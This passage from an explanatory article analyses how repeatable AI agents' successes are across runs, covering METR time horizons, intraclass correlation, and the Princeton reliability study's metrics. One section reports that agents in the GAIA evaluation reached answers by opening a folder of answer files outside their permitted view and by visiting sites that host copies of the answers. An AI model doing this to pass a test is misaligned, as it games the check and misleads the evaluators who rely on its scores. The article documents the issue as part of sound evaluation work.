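An 80% horizon much shorter than the 50% horizon is weak evidence of unequal difficulty, because the gap also depends on how METR fits the curve. A steep logistic curve gives very short tasks a success rate of almost 100%, so even a few failures on easy tasks make the whole fitted curve shallower. For example, METR's March 2026 note reports that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours.

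The note compares several alternatives, including a single slope for all models, curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, and a simple rolling average. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable choices gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. METR also tested how well the curves predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit, and the logistic curve with a single slope did best. But nearly all of these alternatives still give every task of the same length the same success rate, so they can change where the curve crosses 50% but can't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time.

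The exception is a *beta-binomial* variant, which draws each task's success rate from a beta distribution centred near the curve. METR set the variance of these rates to 0.1 × p(1 − p) rather than estimating it, which is equivalent to assuming an ICC of 0.1 among tasks of equal length. With that spread, an agent at its 50% horizon would get six matching results on about 9% of tasks. GPT-5 got them on two thirds, which would require an ICC of about 0.70 under a beta distribution. The variant is useful for checking how much the horizon moves, but because METR chose the small spread, it is not evidence that tasks of equal length are similar.

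### Equal length, unequal difficulty

Estimating the spread requires a model that separates a task's difficulty from its length. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty from the same table of answers. Here the agents are the students and the tasks are the questions. Moss lets average difficulty rise with the logarithm of human time and adds a random amount for each task, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

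This creates two ways to define an 80% horizon. The *typical* horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty, while the *marginal* horizon is the length at which its success rate averages 80% over all tasks. Suppose three tasks of equal length have success rates of 99%, 80% and 10%. Going by the middle task, the agent is 80% reliable at this length, but a user who draws one of the three at random has only a 63% chance of success. The easy task can't make up for the hard one because its success rate can't go above 100%.

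For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss puts the typical 80% horizon at about 21 minutes and the marginal one at under a minute. METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss first argued that METR had measured something like the typical horizon and so overstated, by about a factor of ten, what agents can do at 80% reliability.

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, because it fits the curve to all runs of all tasks at each length, including the hard ones. Moss then withdrew the description of METR's figure as typical, but did not accept that it was marginal either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The disagreement is probably due to Moss including tasks whose human times are only estimates. In this model, an error in a task's length looks like unusual difficulty, so bad estimates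 inflate the spread.

That objection also applies to GPT-5's three groups, since some of the tasks listed at two hours may really be shorter or longer. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. But errors that large are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. On GPT-5's fitted curve, a 40-minute task has a 73% chance of success and a six-hour task has a 31% chance, so six runs at either length would usually include both successes and failures. Timing errors also make the fitted curve shallower than the true one, so they could explain more than this calculation suggests.

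Nguyen and Fithian provide the broadest evidence that the GPT-5 pattern holds for other models. They analysed METR's public data on 26 models and all 228 tasks, grouping the runs by model and task. In 83% of the groups, every run succeeded or every run failed. If task length alone determined the success rate, this would still have been true of about 60% of the groups, because many tasks are much shorter or much longer than a model's horizon. Mixed results were therefore less than half as common as length alone would predict.

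In Nguyen and Fithian's preferred statistical model, the extra agreement arises because a task can be harder than its length suggests for every AI, or unusually hard or easy for one AI in particular. Another agent's failure is a useful warning when a task is hard for every AI, but a user has to learn which tasks are hard for just one agent from that agent's own record. The model estimates the second effect as a correlation between runs, which METR's beta-binomial variant assumed rather than estimated. The correlation also reduces the weight of tasks with many runs, since those runs largely repeat the same information.

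They also found that average difficulty for AIs barely rises with length among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both of the models they proposed predicted results on unseen task families better than the standard approach on all 12 measures, although the improvement came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

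### Newer models and longer tasks

METR has released 34 of its tasks to the public, and its March 2026 note lists the ones that Claude Opus 4.5 did not solve in every run. There are only six. On the other 28 it always succeeded, so just three of the 34 tasks had mixed results. Its successor, Opus 4.6, did as follows on the remaining six:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which of two options does worse | 0% | 0% |
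| Symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Programming contest solutions in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small-scale scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Fixing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

A model can go from never solving a task in one version to always solving it in the next, as the small chat model did. A user caught in Gans's abstention trap would have missed the change.

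A few such tasks can also change the horizon a lot. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes the difference mainly to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, five of which are in the suite. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a small number of tasks can affect the result.

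The problem gets worse as agents approach the end of the suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours. The METR statistician who replied to Moss said that people had been timed on only about five of the 30 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

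On November 20, 2026, METR published a new assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Rerunning tasks that long to see whether a failure repeats is expensive.

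## Research questions asked 64 times: separating task difficulty from chance

An agent can attempt a research question in a couple of minutes, which makes it easier to rerun than a week-long software task. In October 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues ran each of their questions 64 times, enough to estimate each question's success rate fairly closely.

The questions came from two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA questions have short answers, usually a number or a few words, which an agent has to find by searching, calculating or using other tools. The 53 questions in Level 1 need at most one tool and about five steps. The 86 in Level 2 need several tools and five to ten steps, and the 26 in Level 3 can need any number of tools and steps. FRAMES questions require facts from several documents. To save money, Mustahsan and colleagues used only 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions, chosen at random.

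GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, attempted all of GAIA. Models from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek attempted the 50 FRAMES questions and a sample of 50 from GAIA. Another model, o4-mini, compared each answer with the correct one. A run that crashed or took longer than 120 seconds counted as a failure.

| GAIA level | GPT-4o average | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 average | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
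| 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

In five of the six cases, most of the variance comes from differences between questions rather than chance between runs. After GPT-5 succeeds once on a Level 3 question, it has about a 79% chance of succeeding again on the same question, compared with about 16% after one failure.

A question's level does little to predict whether GPT-5 will get it right. Over all 165 questions, knowing each question's level would reduce a forecaster's squared error by only about 1.4%, while knowing GPT-5's success rate on each question would reduce it by about 74%. The number of steps and tools, the obvious guide to difficulty, is almost as uninformative here as task length was for METR's two-hour tasks.

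On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search had the highest average, 77%, and the lowest ICC, 0.496. GPT-4o with search averaged 64% and had the highest ICC, 0.735. The chance that two runs of the same question give different results is 2m(1 − m)(1 − ICC), where m is the average success rate. This comes to about 18% for GPT-5 and 12% for GPT-4o, so GPT-5 was less consistent on these questions despite its higher average.

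Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. That rule would count against replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 on FRAMES, even for a user who only wants more right answers. The error bars around the two averages show whether an improvement is real. An agent's ICC can fall even when the agent improves on every task.

The ICC is more useful for comparing agents with the same average. In the paper's invented example, two agents both average 73%. The agent with an ICC of 0.66 has a 25% chance of success on a task it has just failed, so retrying is usually a waste of time. The agent with an ICC of 0.30 has a 51% chance, so retrying is reasonable.

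### Estimating the ICC from a few runs

To estimate an ICC, start with two quantities. V is the variance of the observed success rates across tasks. W is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. V / (V + W) would be too high, because luck inflates V, as it did in the coin-flip agent's table of five runs per task. With T runs per task, luck adds W/T to V on average. Subtracting it gives:

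ICC = (V − W/T) / (V − W/T + W)

Suppose an agent runs six tasks twice each. It succeeds both times on two tasks, once on two, and never on the other two, so the observed rates are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their squared distances from the mean of 0.5 add up to 1, and dividing by 5 (one less than the number of tasks) gives V = 0.2. A task's two results have a sample variance of 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match, so averaging over the six tasks gives W = (0.5 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.167.

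Luck accounts for 0.167 / 2 = 0.083 of V, which leaves 0.117 for real differences between tasks. The corrected ICC is 0.117 / 0.283 = 0.41. Without the correction, it would be 0.2 / 0.367 = 0.55.

The error can be much larger than that. With two runs per task, the uncorrected formula gives a coin-flip agent an ICC of about 1/3 when the true value is 0. Adding tasks doesn't help, because every task contributes the same bias. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) tested this on differences between pairs of models, using five answers per question from a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without the correction, the estimated variance between questions was off by about 70%, even when the set was resampled to 2,000 questions.

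The corrected formula is the standard one from the analysis of variance. It has a small bias in the other direction, according to the *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, but this matters little when the ICC is high.

Mustahsan and colleagues left V uncorrected, which changes the meaning of one of their main findings. They report that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks but needs 32 or more on complex reasoning. In their data it falls steadily as runs accumulate, and they attribute this to early estimates that overstate the differences between questions. The correction removes most of that fall:

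| Model and GAIA level | 2 runs, published | 2 runs, corrected | 64 runs, published | 64 runs, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Level 1 | 0.648 | 0.57 | 0.561 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, Level 2 | 0.706 | 0.66 | 0.662 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, Level 3 | 0.428 | 0.20 | 0.304 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5, Level 1 | 0.797 | 0.77 | 0.774 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, Level 2 | 0.774 | 0.75 | 0.745 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5, Level 3 | 0.686 | 0.63 | 0.629 | 0.63 |

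In five of the six rows, two runs per question give almost the same corrected ICC as 64 runs do. The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, where two runs of 26 questions would contain only three or four successes in total. The advice to make 8, 16 or 32 runs therefore mostly reflects how many runs it takes for the bias to become small. Anyone who subtracts W/T can estimate an ICC from far fewer runs if they have enough tasks.

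### More tasks or more runs

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between running many tasks a few times and running a few tasks many times. If n tasks drawn at random get T runs each, the variance of the measured average is:

Var(p)/n + mean of p(1 − p) / (nT)

The second term depends only on the total number of runs, nT. The first shrinks only with more tasks, so running as many different tasks as possible once each gives the most precise average. But running each task only once can't show which tasks the agent completes reliably.

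The table below shows the trade-off for 400 runs of an agent that always solves a third of tasks, never solves another third, and has an even chance of solving each of the rest. Its average success rate is 50% and its ICC is 2/3. The last three columns give standard errors, the typical size of the error in each estimate.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Average success rate | ICC | Success rate on one even-chance task |
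|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points | no estimate | no estimate |
| 200 | 2 | 3.2 points | 0.05 | 35 points |
| 100 | 4 | 4.3 points | 0.05 | 25 points |
| 25 | 16 | 8.3 points | 0.09 | 13 points |
| 10 | 40 | 13 points | 0.15 | 8 points |

One run per task is best for measuring the average success rate, two to four for the ICC, and as many as possible for the success rate on a particular task. Someone who wants all three could run every task twice, then rerun only the tasks they are considering giving to the agent.

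Rerunning the same tasks soon adds little precision to the average. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the ICC 1/3. Compared with a single run, running every question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and six times by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, or in general by more than 1 − ICC. At GPT-5's ICC of about 0.74 on GAIA Level 2, unlimited reruns would cut the variance by about 26%, which shrinks the standard error by only 14%.

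GPT-5's result on Level 3 shows that repeating runs does little to make an average more precise when there are few questions. GPT-5 made 1,664 runs on 26 questions, yet the 95% confidence interval for its average success rate is still 28% to 60%. A single run on each of 400 such questions would have given an interval of about 5 points either side of the average.

This assumes that the developer wants to know about tasks beyond the ones in the test. A user with 20 fixed weekly tasks cares only about those, so the first term of the formula disappears and every extra run makes the estimate more precise. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation, the standard error falls from 7.3 percentage points to about 2 if only the 20 simulated tasks matter. They add that no number of runs can correct for a set of tasks that doesn't represent the work the agent will do.

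### What else changes an ICC

The ICC depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task in an easy set and a 10% chance on every task in a hard set. Within each set, the ICC is 0 because every task has the same chance of success. If equal numbers of both are combined, the ICC becomes 0.64. Despite this high ICC, a user who can already tell easy tasks from hard ones would learn nothing more about the agent's chance of success on a task from a trial run.

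In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave an agent four scientific tasks in 432 configurations, which varied the model, the time limit, the instructions and other settings, with five runs of each. Their ICC measures differences between configurations, not between tasks, so it isn't comparable with the GAIA figures. They warn that pooling raw scores from several tasks would count differences between tasks as differences between configurations, making the pooled ICC higher than the ICC on any single task, so they subtracted each task's mean first. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, the pooled ICC was 0.46, so 54% of the variance came from rerunning the same configuration.

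**Averages near 0% or 100%.** Mustahsan and colleagues call GPT-4o's single-run results on Level 3 "essentially unreliable" because the ICC is only 0.304. But GPT-4o gets the same result on two runs of the same Level 3 question about 91% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5, whose ICC is twice as high. GPT-4o is consistent because it nearly always fails. Its average success rate is 6.6%, which makes the total variance so small that a few lucky successes account for most of it.

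A single question can also change the ICC substantially when the average success rate is this low. If GPT-4o had always solved one of the 26 questions, instead of solving it at its average rate, its ICC would have risen from 0.30 to about 0.56. When the average is this close to 0% or 100%, the ICC is hard to interpret without also knowing how often repeated runs disagree.

**Timeouts.** If an agent can answer a question but a slow website pushes one run in five past the 120-second limit, its measured success rate on that question is 80%. The ICC counts those failures as inconsistency in the agent. That is fair for a user with the same time limit, but it understates how dependable the agent is for a user who can wait. If a question always times out, the failure is repeatable and can raise the ICC.

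Grading errors can also be random or repeatable. If a grader reversed 5% of its verdicts at random, an agent that always solved the same half of the tasks would have a measured ICC of 0.81 instead of 1. A grader that always rejected the same correct answer would create a repeatable failure, like the tests that looked for scripts in the wrong folder. Mustahsan and colleagues expected o4-mini's grading errors to have a minimal effect, but they did not test whether it graded consistently.

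Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, removed much of this noise by excluding runs that failed because of a dead server or exhausted credit, and by grading with scripts that always gave the same verdict on the same output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 87 professional tasks five times, and differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variance in its scores. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, report ICCs from 0.71 to 0.82 for four combinations of model and software in 147,002 runs of bug-fixing tasks. Both results are around the top of the range that Mustahsan and colleagues found, but the tasks and models differ too, so cleaner scoring may not be the reason.

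Even a clean measurement may give a different result when repeated. In the 87-task test, 25% of tasks moved between failure, partial credit and a pass over the five runs. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 five more times on 50 of those tasks with the same settings, 46% of the 50 moved between those outcomes. They had chosen the 50 to cover every difficulty tier and score band, which may explain part of the gap. Apart from that, the agent looked much steadier in the first batch of five runs than in the second.

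## Fourteen models run five times on each task: the Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran each agent five times on each task and scored how well the results agreed, which they call consistency. They also asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded, to measure how well it recognized its own failures, which they call predictability.

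Their February 2026 preprint covered 14 models, according to a review on PREreview. The final version, published at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, covers 15, as does Princeton University's live tracker. The group added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 and dropped a few, such as Gemini 3.0 Pro. The oldest remaining models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, date from early 2024.

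The agents attempted the 165 GAIA questions that Mustahsan and colleagues used, and airline tasks from τ-bench. In the airline tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up, changes or cancels bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, so the final results use only the remaining 26. The tracker gives the two benchmarks equal weight, so one airline task counts about six times as much as one GAIA question.

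Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it, so causes such as server load account for much of the variation.

### The first formula counted only unanimous tasks

*Outcome consistency* is supposed to run from 1, when all the runs of a task have the same result, down to 0, when they split evenly. The preprint's formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* sets out, didn't do this. For a task with an observed success rate of p̂, it was:

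1 − (sample variance of the results) / p̂(1 − p̂)

The sample variance divides the sum of squared deviations by K − 1, where K is the number of runs, while p̂(1 − p̂) is the same sum divided by K. The ratio of the first to the second is therefore K / (K − 1) for any mix of successes and failures. With five runs it is 1.25, which gives the task a score of −0.25, and the software raised negative scores to 0. A task with matching results has zero variance and scored 1. The average over tasks was therefore the share of tasks on which all the runs had the same result.

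The old results confirm this, since every outcome score in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* is a multiple of 1/26. An agent with an average success rate of 50.0% had an outcome score of 0.54, so it got the same result on every run for 14 of the 26 tasks.

The share of unanimous tasks is reasonable to report but makes a poor scale. It counts four successes in five runs the same as three. It also falls with more runs. An agent with a 0.9 chance of success on every task would average a share of 0.73 with three runs, 0.59 with five and 0.12 with twenty.

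The old scores are still informative when read as the share of tasks on which all five results matched. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* gives results for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting on all 50 original airline tasks. The model averaged 51.6% and scored 0.44, so all five results matched on 22 tasks. A coin-flip agent would typically have about three such tasks. With an average this close to 50%, and allowing for luck, 22 matching tasks imply an ICC of about 0.33 if the other 28 all split three to two, and about 0.55 if they all split four to one.

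Four readers independently reported the mistake: Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado. The corrected score for a task is:

(2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds on all five runs or on none, 0.36 if it succeeds on four or one, and 0.04 if it succeeds on three or two. Outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

### What the corrected score measures

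As the number of runs grows, p̂ approaches the true success rate p, and the score approaches (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). Two runs of a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the score approaches 1 minus twice that probability. A score of 0.6 means that rerunning a task changes the result 20% of the time.

When each task is run only a few times, chance inflates the score, just as it inflates an uncorrected ICC. On average, the score is too high by (1 − C)/K, where C is the long-run score and K is the number of runs per task.

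| Agent | Long-run score | Average score with five runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-subset | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| p = 0.9 on every task | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Always fails | 1 | 1 | undefined |

The last two agents show why the score should be reported with the average success rate. An agent with p = 0.9 on every task scores 0.64 because its runs mostly agree, even though no task is harder for it than another. An agent that can't do any of the tasks gets a perfect score because it fails on every run.

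The link to the ICC takes only a few steps. Since (2p − 1)² is 4(p − 0.5)², its average over tasks is four times the mean squared distance of p from 0.5. That distance splits into the variance of p and the distance of the average, m, from 0.5:

C = 4 Var(p) + (2m − 1)²

When m = 0.5 the last term is zero, and 4 Var(p) is Var(p) / 0.25, which is the ICC. At any other average, substituting ICC × m(1 − m) for Var(p) gives:

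C = ICC + (1 − ICC)(2m − 1)²

So the score is never below the ICC, and its minimum is (2m − 1)², which an agent gets if it is equally likely to succeed on every task. That minimum is 0 at an average success rate of 50%, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%. This metric therefore isn't independent of raw accuracy in the ordinary statistical sense, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way.

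Princeton chose not to subtract the effect of luck because the score is meant to describe the observed runs, not estimate what further runs would do. That is defensible as long as every agent has the same number of runs, but the tracker's airline results suggest that they don't. Princeton reports a success rate of 60.3% for GPT-5.2, which fits 47 successes in 78 runs, or three runs on each of 26 tasks. Five runs per task would make 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 60.3%. The outcome consistency of 0.795 also fits three runs per task, with the same result every time on 20 tasks and mixed results on six. A coin-flip agent would average an outcome consistency of 1/3 with three runs per task and 0.2 with five, so agents with fewer runs have an advantage.

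Multiplying the reported score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1 removes the effect of luck. A reported 0.2 from five runs then becomes 0, the correct score for the coin-flip agent.

### Two agents near 50%

Two agents in the tracker have almost the same average success rate but noticeably different outcome consistency. One has a success rate of 50.3% and a consistency score of 0.55, and the other has 49.9% and 0.67. Judging by the results Princeton lists for other models, they are probably OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.2 at its medium reasoning setting.

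The figures 0.55 and 0.67 can't be read as ICCs. Both agents' averages are close to 50%, but each average combines two benchmarks, and neither agent is near 50% on either. Princeton's *Benchmark* table for GAIA gives half of each average, and the other half follows by subtraction. The ICCs below also remove the floor and the effect of luck.

| | Probably o1 | Probably GPT-5.2 (medium) |
|---|---|---|
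| Average success rate, combined | 50.3% | 49.9% |
| Outcome consistency, combined | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| GAIA success rate | 34.4% | 31.8% |
| GAIA outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| GAIA ICC | about 0.42 | about 0.50 |
| τ-bench success rate | about 66% | about 68% |
| τ-bench outcome consistency | about 0.52 | about 0.69 |
| τ-bench ICC | about 0.33 | about 0.47 |

The τ-bench success rates are consistent with five runs per task for the model that is probably o1 and three for the one that is probably GPT-5.2. The last row accounts for these run counts. GPT-5.2 still appears more repeatable than o1 on both benchmarks, but its ICCs are lower than the headline scores suggest.

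The difference between 0.55 and 0.67 matters less to a user than it may appear to. After one success on a GAIA question, the chance of succeeding again on the same question is about 62% for the model that is probably o1 and 66% for the one that is probably GPT-5.2. After one failure, the chance of success is about 20% and 16%, respectively. The gap on τ-bench is larger, but it would arise if about five tasks changed from mixed results to the same result on every run.

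Two Google models are better examples of agents with success rates near 50%, because their averages are close to that on a single benchmark. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 52.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 46.7%, according to Princeton's *Provider* table for Google. Both had an outcome consistency of 0.73. Allowing for luck over five runs, that is an ICC of about 0.66 for each, nearly the same as the 2/3 for GPT-5 on METR's two-hour tasks.

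### Accuracy rose faster than consistency

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks, which are more structured, make it easier for agents to behave consistently, though the benchmarks differ in other ways too.

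Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency covers outcomes, the actions an agent takes, and the time and money it uses. Robustness compares success rates before and after a change such as a failing tool or a reworded instruction. Predictability is based on the agent's stated confidence. Robustness was already close to its maximum for most models, ranging only from 0.84 to 0.99 on the tracker. A third of the overall score therefore had little room to rise, so comparing the score's slope with accuracy's makes the gap between them look wider than it would on a common scale.

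GPT-5.5 succeeded on 62.8% of its GAIA runs, almost double GPT-5.2's 33.2%, but its outcome consistency was only slightly higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.58. For both models, rerunning a question changes the result about a quarter of the time.

But a user would notice a large improvement. With the effect of luck removed, the chance that two runs of the same question both succeed rose from about 20% to 50%, while the chance that both fail fell from about 54% to 25%. Outcome consistency counts repeated success and repeated failure equally, so it can stay flat while an agent becomes far more dependable.

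The same property makes the finding on smaller models harder to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and propose that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task. The extreme example is Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest agent on the tracker, which averaged 16.7% over the two benchmarks but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.71.

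Much of that 0.80 comes from repeated failure. In the Princeton study, Claude 3 Haiku had a success rate of 20.5% on the airline tasks and an outcome consistency of 0.76. An agent with a 20.5% chance of success on every task would have an average consistency of 0.57 over three runs. On GAIA, Haiku succeeded 12.9% of the time and had a consistency of 0.84, while an agent with a 12.9% chance on every task would average 0.64 over five runs.

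GPT-5.5's success rate on the airline tasks is 79.5% in Princeton's *Agent* profile of the model, which equals Haiku's failure rate. The floor is therefore the same for both, and GPT-5.5 has the higher outcome consistency, a little over 0.8. The claim about larger models may still be right, but testing it would require comparing models with similar success rates or removing the floor first.

The results by difficulty call for similar caution. Rabanser and colleagues expected results to vary most on GAIA's middle level, since agents should nearly always succeed on easy questions and almost never on hard ones. Instead, consistency usually rose or fell steadily from Level 1 to Level 3. The formula would give a steady fall for an agent whose success rate drops from high to about 50%, and a steady rise for one whose rate starts near 50% and drops from there.

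Across runs of a task, agents chose similar kinds of action but in different orders, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". The varying order matters more to a company that has to audit each step than to a user who only needs the right booking.

### Whether an agent knows it has failed

An agent that fails on the same tasks each time would be much easier to use if it could point out those failures. The usefulness of its stated confidence depends on two properties of that confidence.

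*Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks on which it states 80% confidence. The Princeton study sorts tasks into ten bands by confidence and takes the gap between the average confidence and the success rate in each band. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each band.

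*Discrimination* is an agent's ability to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. The score is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means the agent was more confident about every success than about any failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If it succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence, its calibration is perfect but its discrimination is 0.5, and a user learns nothing about any particular task. If it states 99% after every success and 95% after every failure, its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is poor. A user who noticed the pattern could still separate the successes from the failures without error.

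Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. For example, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, discrimination rose from 0.57 to about 0.72 on τ-bench's airline tasks but fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on GAIA.

Google's models show how calibration can improve without any gain in self-knowledge:

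| Model | GAIA success | GAIA calibration | GAIA discrimination | τ-bench success | τ-bench calibration | τ-bench discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 59.0% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 71.8% | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 82.1% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

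An agent that claimed 100% confidence on every task would have a calibration score equal to its success rate, because the gap between its confidence and its results would be its failure rate. Its discrimination would be 0.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes very close to this on both benchmarks. Its calibration on τ-bench is 0.81, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and that gain almost exactly matches its gain in success rate. The newer model is better calibrated because it fails less often, not because it is noticeably better at recognising its failures.

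This explanation doesn't apply to every model. GPT-5.2 had a GAIA calibration score of 0.81 with a success rate of only 33.2%, so it must often have stated low confidence.

A stricter test is whether an agent's stated confidence predicts its results better than a constant forecast equal to its average success rate, m, which has a mean squared error of m(1 − m). On GAIA, only two of the 15 agents clearly passed. GPT-5.5 had an error of 0.20, against 0.23 for the constant forecast, and an agent that averaged 68.5% had 0.16 against 0.22. GPT-5.2 roughly tied, and the other 12 did worse. A user who knew the average success rate of one of those 12 would forecast its results better from that average than from its stated confidence, at least until they had learned to correct the confidence.

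A model with more repeatable results can also have less informative confidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash has an ICC of about 0.70 on GAIA, assuming five runs per question, so its failures are mostly repeatable. But its discrimination score, which measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is only 0.57. GPT-5.5 has a lower ICC, about 0.47, and a discrimination score of 0.76. GPT-5.5's confidence is therefore useful, but a user would learn more about Gemini 3.5 Flash by rerunning a question than by asking how confident it is.

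The agents rated their confidence after finishing, when they had already seen any error messages and dead ends, so even if the ratings separated successes from failures well, they would not predict a failure in advance. Such a rating can help check a result and might prompt a retry or a review, but it doesn't help a user decide which tasks to hand over. An agent asked beforehand, as in other studies, has much less information.

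### Leaked answers, missing tools and wrong answer keys

While preparing the final version, the Princeton group found three ways for agents to reach the GAIA answers. The file with each task's input also held the correct answer, and agents meant to see only part of the file could open the folder where all of it was stored. File paths for attachments contained the benchmark's name. Some agents also went to websites that host copies of the answers. The group removed the answers from the files and the name from the paths, and blocked the most common of these sites.

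The same audit found faults that put the agents at a disadvantage. A missing software component made them fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet, and they had a function for reading restricted files but none for writing them.

Both kinds of fault can make results look more repeatable. If an agent finds the answer file every time, it will always succeed on a question it couldn't otherwise answer. An agent that can't open spreadsheets will always fail questions that it could answer if the files opened. Rerunning the tasks would not expose either fault. The GAIA scores from before and after the repairs are not directly comparable, and anyone using the older scores should allow for both faults.

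Rabanser and colleagues tested the effect of faulty grading by comparing results on the original 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 clean ones. On the clean tasks, every model had a higher success rate and almost all had better predictability, mainly because calibration improved. A wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it solves a task and is rightly confident in its answer. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because wrong answer keys can cause repeatable failures, and the formula scores those as perfect consistency.

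Reviewers at ICML also objected that the work measures reliability but doesn't define it. Rabanser and colleagues considered changing the title but kept it because other researchers had already cited the preprint under that name. They now describe their account of reliability as a working one, meant for measurement.

The Princeton researchers also acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tested only one *scaffold* for each benchmark. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools, and the same model could have a different reliability profile with another one. Running at temperature 0 may also overstate an agent's reliability in practice if the agent needs a higher temperature to reach its best success rate.

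## Customer-service and computer-use agents that must succeed on every run

The airline tasks in the Princeton study come from τ-bench, the 2024 benchmark for which Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k. The benchmark also has 115 tasks set in an online shop. In both settings the agent must follow a written policy, and another language model plays the customer. A run succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent told the customer everything they needed to know.

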